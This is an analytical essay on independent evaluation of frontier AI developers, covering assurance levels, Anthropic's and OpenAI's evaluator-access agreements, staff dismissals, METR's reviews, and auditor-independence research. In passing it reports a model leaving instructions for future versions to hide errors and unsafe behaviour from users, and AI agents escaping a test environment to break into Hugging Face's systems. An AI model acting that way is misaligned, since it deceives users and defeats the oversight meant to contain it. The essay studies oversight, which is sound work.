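Brundage and colleagues created AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale from 1 to 4 that describes how much a reviewer has to take on trust. AALs differ from accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, although both indicate how far to rely on a conclusion.

At AAL-1, the reviewer relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this level the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. In the hacking case, an AAL-1 reviewer might read the transcripts and confirm the 14 successes, but accept the developer's word that the transcripts were complete.

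AAL-2 requires reviewers to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The reviewer in the example might compare the transcripts with the company's computing records and ask whether staff were already using a stronger model. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

From AAL-3 upwards, the reviewer assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4, it can rule out materially significant deception by the company, such as handing over a weakened model or doctored logs. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots to make them feasible.

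The proposed access grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a developer might show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

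The scale deals with trust in the company, which is only part of the difficulty with capability evaluations. An AAL-4 reviewer could establish that nobody had lied about the hacking tests and still not know whether a better harness would have raised the score.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

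METR is in the highest of three tiers of access for evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge these publicly. Evaluators in the third tier also get access close to an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second.

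Anthropic has therefore given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR may not see, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* listed customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction. The difference matters for architecture (how a model is built), because a detail that METR may see but not publish can still inform its conclusions.

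SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, if no review appears, outsiders cannot tell whether SecureBio is still working or Anthropic has refused. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so it will decide once it has read what SecureBio wrote.

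The terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. A recurring problem was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to the risk of its models. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

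### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four have different tasks, and the terms of Apollo's agreement are the best known.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported in his newsletter on AI. They will examine whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them in line with their developers' intentions. OpenAI had earlier published a worrying example, described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*: during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo will test four claims:

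1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, evaluation results, and records of behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged. Apollo will also get the tools and computing power to run its own tests. But access covers only the models, periods and questions that the two sides have agreed, so Apollo would have to negotiate before following up a sign of trouble in any other model. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*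 (2026) reported that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

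A stricter rule covers what employees say. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that one training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo could look for the run in the training data and publish what it found. If it didn't have access to the run, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

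Employees can misremember or speak about work they only half know, which is a fair reason for such a rule. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over the facts missing from its records, which are the facts interviews are most useful for finding.

METR's first task is to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. METR may set its own priorities within this run, sample versions of the model from different points in the training, and read transcripts and monitoring records. It might find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. A second METR assessment, of the monitors, was still under discussion at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

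Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, a process few outsiders have been able to observe. Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside models (interpretability), will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He is right under the definition of assurance used here, because the findings mainly serve the developer.

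| Arrangement | Approval needed to publish | What the developer may redact | What the reviewer may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anthropic can refuse publication altogether | No right of reply announced |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Information subject to required redactions | May challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined categories | May challenge redactions in public without revealing the content |
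| OpenAI, first phase (Apollo Research) | Not for its conclusions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | May explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring evaluators into his company. But Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

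Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed weeks earlier, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the programme voluntarily and thought the four evaluators were credible, but he judged that the programme did not meet the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's 12 September statement.

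OpenAI describes this as a first phase. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for assessors to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access would let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated."

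Both descriptions can be accurate. Apollo and METR will see training records that outside evaluators have rarely seen, but an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without clearing it first. The critics are right that the terms fall short of the pledge, and OpenAI does not really dispute this in its replies. The comparison with Anthropic is mixed. METR has much wider access there than any evaluator has at OpenAI, but Apollo is freer to publish its conclusions than SecureBio is.

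### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CNBC (2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own agents had left a test environment and broken into the platform's systems. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody specified what he had said or when, and that he got nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspected that the real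 reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

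OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. The company told reporters that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI did not publish details of the violations. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers.

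Outsiders cannot settle who is right. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets, and may be unable to explain them without revealing more. But the effect on reviewers depends on what the remaining employees believe. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Employees who don't know which conversation could get them fired are likely to say less, even to a reviewer OpenAI has invited. In DeAngelo's terms, this lowers the chance that a reviewer will find a breach, which no right to publish can make up for.

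### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this section of the report using additional non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

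Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. It considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing of the questions a problem. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer, and a single answer can shift the result of a small survey by several percentage points.

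METR also objected to the argument's logic, which better survey data would not have fixed. Anthropic's argument dealt with models that fully automate research, but a model could substantially speed up AI research long before that, and METR thought this could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. But by the time of the review, METR had also run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, which suggested that the model could not automate a key field. The lack of any public report that it had done so suggested the same. A simple yes or no on the conclusion would not have shown that Anthropic had reached a probably correct answer on poor evidence. The same method might give a wrong answer for a more capable model.

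METR published two versions of its review. The original, which METR advised readers to use, assessed Anthropic's report as METR first received it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported and kept its objections to the survey. Publishing both versions let readers see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded and distinguish Anthropic's original work from the later changes.

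### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

In its next large project at Anthropic, METR learned much more than it was allowed to publish. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and its forecasts for future ones, and let METR interview its researchers.

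METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

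The unreleased models made a difference to the result. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. With data from the newer models, METR's estimate on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An observer who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the internal models ruled this reading out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.)

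METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Access also helped METR judge informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

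Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader category than the narrow ones in its third tier. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. According to METR's summary of the redactions, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

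Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic kept the causes of the speedup secret because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

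The second reason is serious, and it would apply even to a company with no commercial interests. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the world from faster AI development or protected the company's business.

METR thought the public could not judge the evidence for itself or reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere, and so had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. For example, METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it admitted that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it had no confidence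 in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers lacked the material they would need to reach a different conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's safety promises, and thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably already been crossed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

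McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Under METR's current terms, Anthropic would have to fit each redaction into one of the narrow categories, and METR could dispute it publicly. It is hard to say how much more METR could have published, because that depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture". Brundage and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the public gets a redacted version while the board and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. A regulator with the expertise to read it could check METR's interpretation without giving competitors the roadmap that worries McCandlish.

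## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In most kinds of auditing, the organisation under review chooses its reviewer and pays the fee, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AI evaluation partly breaks this pattern. METR takes no payment for assessing a developer's risks, but the developer still decides whether to give it access. Some other evaluators charge for their work. The best evidence on how much such arrangements matter comes from factories in western India, where the same auditing firms reported different pollution levels depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their reports.

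### How a review can go wrong without fraud

A reviewer that earns 40 per cent of its income from one developer knows, even without a threat, that a harsh report might lose it that income. It can yield to this pressure without writing anything false, for example by dropping a request for another week of testing or moving a serious caveat from the summary to an appendix.

A developer can also get a favourable review by choosing its evaluator carefully. Suppose a model is close to a capability threshold, and three honest evaluators use different methods, so that each independently has an even chance of concluding that the model is below it. A developer that picks one at random gets the answer it wants half the time. If it can find out which way all three lean and hire one that favours it, it gets an honest report with that answer 87.5 per cent of the time, failing only when all three lean the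 other way (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). Over the years, evaluators with lenient methods would also win more work than strict ones, even if none changed its methods to please a client.

Reviewers can also be biased without noticing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested for this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Their participants read about a fictional company up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of the two. The auditors gave a public and a private estimate of the company's value, and were paid more the more accurate the private one was. Both estimates favoured the client. Auditors who were only trying to please a client should have given more neutral figures in private, so the researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased assessments.

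Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported a similar result with professionals in 2002. They gave 139 auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined the company was their client were on average 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another company that did business with it.

These experiments isolate the effect of taking a side, but they used imaginary clients, so they cannot show how strong the bias is after years of real fees, or how much lawsuits and review by colleagues reduce it. If the bias is common, though, ethics codes and disclosure will help less than one might hope, because an auditor who sincerely believes an overly lenient finding doesn't know there is anything to report. AI evaluators also face many ambiguous cases. For instance, when a model fails a hacking task, the evaluator has to judge whether the model lacked the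 ability or the harness was poor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, samples its air and water, and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any who filed false reports.

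But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and the prices were suspiciously low. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants had all told the researchers beforehand that the system produced unreliable information.

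The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for some plants and keep them for others. Their sample was the 473 plants subject to this type of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 plants came under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
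- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These "backchecks" were unannounced, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit visit.
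- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and independently measured pollution under both systems.

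Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Most of these readings fell just below the limit. The backchecks put 59 per cent of the plants above it. The backcheck readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they should have if plants were saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
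|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as compliant, compared with backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck readings, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 standard deviations too low |

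The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the drop was not simply due to better auditors joining the new scheme. The evidence within firms is weaker for the gap between audits and backchecks, where the estimate was similar in size to the overall one but not statistically significant.

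The researchers also measured emissions independently about six months after the last audits, and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. The fall came mainly from water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. Most of the fall was at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because honest reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of heavy penalties. The regulator seldom took its most severe actions over readings just above a limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

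### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show which of the four changes (random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay) made the difference, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Separating their effects would have required groups with different combinations, and the researchers judged their sample too small for that. They also expected some of the changes to have little effect alone. A higher flat fee changes nothing if the plant can still secretly pay the auditor and nobody checks the readings. Backchecks alone still leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, as long as plants hire them.

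When auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for trends. This is consistent with the bonus having an effect, but it started at the same time for the whole group, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent backcheck there, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

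Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost around $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that two years may be too short a test, since backcheckers could eventually start colluding with auditors. Their emissions results exclude plants in a concurrent experiment on how often the regulator inspected plants.

Backchecks may be the easiest part to copy for AI. In the invented case of a model that solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, a second reviewer could check eight tasks (20 per cent) chosen at random. If the first reviewer had misreported five of the 40, the second would have about a 69 per cent chance of checking at least one of those five. The second reviewer would need to compare transcripts as well as rerun the tasks, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

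But a backcheck with the same weak harness would confirm a score that is too low. A second visit can estimate the true value of a pollution reading, but there is no comparable way to measure a model's maximum ability, so a bonus for accuracy would in practice reward an evaluator for agreeing with whoever did the backcheck. Random assignment and central payment do not depend on knowing the right answer, and could work even where the technical standard is poor.

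### What financial auditing and bond ratings add

In ordinary financial auditing, nobody assigns auditors at random, so researchers have looked for signs that auditors go easier on clients who pay them more. Many of these studies concern non-audit services, such as tax advice or consulting, that an auditor sells to a company it also audits. An auditor that hopes to win or keep this work has another reason not to upset the client.

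*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined what about 3,000 companies paid their auditors, as disclosed in the first half of 2001 under a new American rule. Where the auditor earned more from non-audit work, the company was more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. It also had larger unexplained accounting adjustments, the part of profit that depends most on managers' estimates. Both are common signs that managers have manipulated the figures. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs.

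DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached a different conclusion in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied more than a thousand financially distressed companies to see which received a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that the company may not survive the coming year. Companies hate these warnings, which can frighten off lenders. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors with large consulting fees should have issued fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between going-concern opinions and either non-audit or audit fees.

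Both results could be right. An auditor that gives no warning about a company that then fails can expect lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which may outweigh the consulting income. An auditor that lets managers pick a generous estimate is less likely to face consequences. The first study's measure is also more indirect, because it is based on the client's accounts rather than on a decision the auditor made. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing or restructuring, which could produce unusual accounting adjustments even if the auditor is strict. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither study can rule out such differences between companies.

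The bond market comes closer to an experiment, because the payer changed while the product stayed much the same. Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, around 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from the years around S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower quality.

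Because the comparison uses the same bonds, a change in the kind of bonds on sale cannot explain the result, though S&P may have changed in other ways in 1974. The higher ratings were also not necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before. But without the fees, it is hard to explain why the result was concentrated among the more tempting bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

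### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 it had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

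The Enron case does not fit well with DeAngelo's argument that large audit firms are more independent because they have more clients to lose. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm still did not stop the fraud. The money mattered much more to the Houston office and the partners who handled the account there. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if one team's jobs depended on a single developer, even if the organisation had many funders.

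We can learn from Enron that a failure of this kind is possible, and perhaps how it happens, but not how often consulting fees corrupt audits. People study Enron because it collapsed, and many other companies bought consulting from their auditors without a scandal. Andersen also earned large fees from the audit itself, so even in this case it is hard to say whether the audit fees or the consulting fees mattered, or whether incompetence alone would have been enough. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but the companies continued to pay for their audits.

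### METR's money

METR relies mainly on donations. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a small contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, including its reviews of developers' reports and its capability evaluations.

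This independence is now better funded. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of an earlier award at about $17 million, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the total of several donors' commitments and the second is a single award. Even so, METR can now lose any one developer's goodwill and still pay its staff.

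Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other developers have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge for using a model. METR calls the quantity of tokens significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so its general work would become more expensive if a developer stopped supplying them. Access to unreleased models matters even more, because donors cannot buy it for METR.

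Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial part. It is debatable whether METR meets the operational part, because its most important work at Anthropic requires access that Anthropic controls.

In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would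 generally have a conflict of interest.

The point about authority is the strongest, because refusing a fee doesn't stop the developer from choosing another reviewer next time. But the flat no goes too far. METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that the company's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. A reviewer that could never act as a check would be unlikely to publish such unwelcome findings about a company whose access it needed. They don't prove that METR is unbiased, though, because outsiders can't see what it decided not to pursue.

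Donors may also have preferences about what reviewers find. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put substantial money into research on AI risks. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the movement, but notes that this does not mean the Amodei family funds METR. Donors who worry about AI might prefer reviewers who find danger, whereas a paying developer would usually prefer reassurance, and these two pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

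### Evaluators that charge

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, on the grounds that a working evaluation industry has to compensate evaluators properly. But it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

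Reviewers have good reasons to charge. Donations can stop, and a developer that pays the full cost of a review cannot treat it as a favour from charity. The Gujarat auditors also show the risk of setting a fee too low to cover the work. But Apollo's ban on outcome-dependent fees covers only the current contract. No rule of Apollo's can prevent a developer from paying the agreed amount for a critical report and then hiring someone else for the next job.

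A large commercial firm would depend less on any one evaluation fee, but it may have other business with the developer. In October 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators, less than a year after the two companies announced a business partnership. Accenture's position therefore resembles that of an auditor with consulting income. Because the accounting studies conflict, we can't firmly predict from them what Accenture will do. If the reassuring study is right about why auditors issue warnings despite their fees, Accenture's willingness to warn of a danger depends largely on whether it would face lawsuits or public embarrassment for missing one. AI evaluators have little experience of either so far.

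Brundage and colleagues want restrictions on such additional services, public registers of conflicts of interest, and disclosure of all financial and advisory ties. They call revenue from a client "material" if one could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. This definition sensibly avoids a fixed percentage, but it leaves the evaluator and the developer to argue about what is reasonable unless someone else decides.

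### Shares and job moves

Staff at the evaluating organisation have their own money and careers at stake, in addition to the organisation's payment. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they might review. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so they may still own them when they join an evaluating organisation. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a damaging report cut the share price by 5 per cent, which could easily outweigh any bonus from the evaluating organisation. Apollo's answer is to keep such a person off the evaluation, which works if the organisation has enough other experts.

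The best-qualified reviewers have often worked for developers. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Xataka reported that Joe Benton had just joined METR from Anthropic, and that Josh Engels had come from DeepMind. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that the economist Tom Cunningham, most recently a data scientist at OpenAI, had joined. Such people know where a developer's records are likely to be weak. They may also go easier on former colleagues, or harder on an employer they left unhappily.

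Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators moving to jobs at developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, and developers can pay far more than a nonprofit. Barnes explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, and that soaring pay at those companies meant its hiring was limited by how much money it could raise. By 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she said METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

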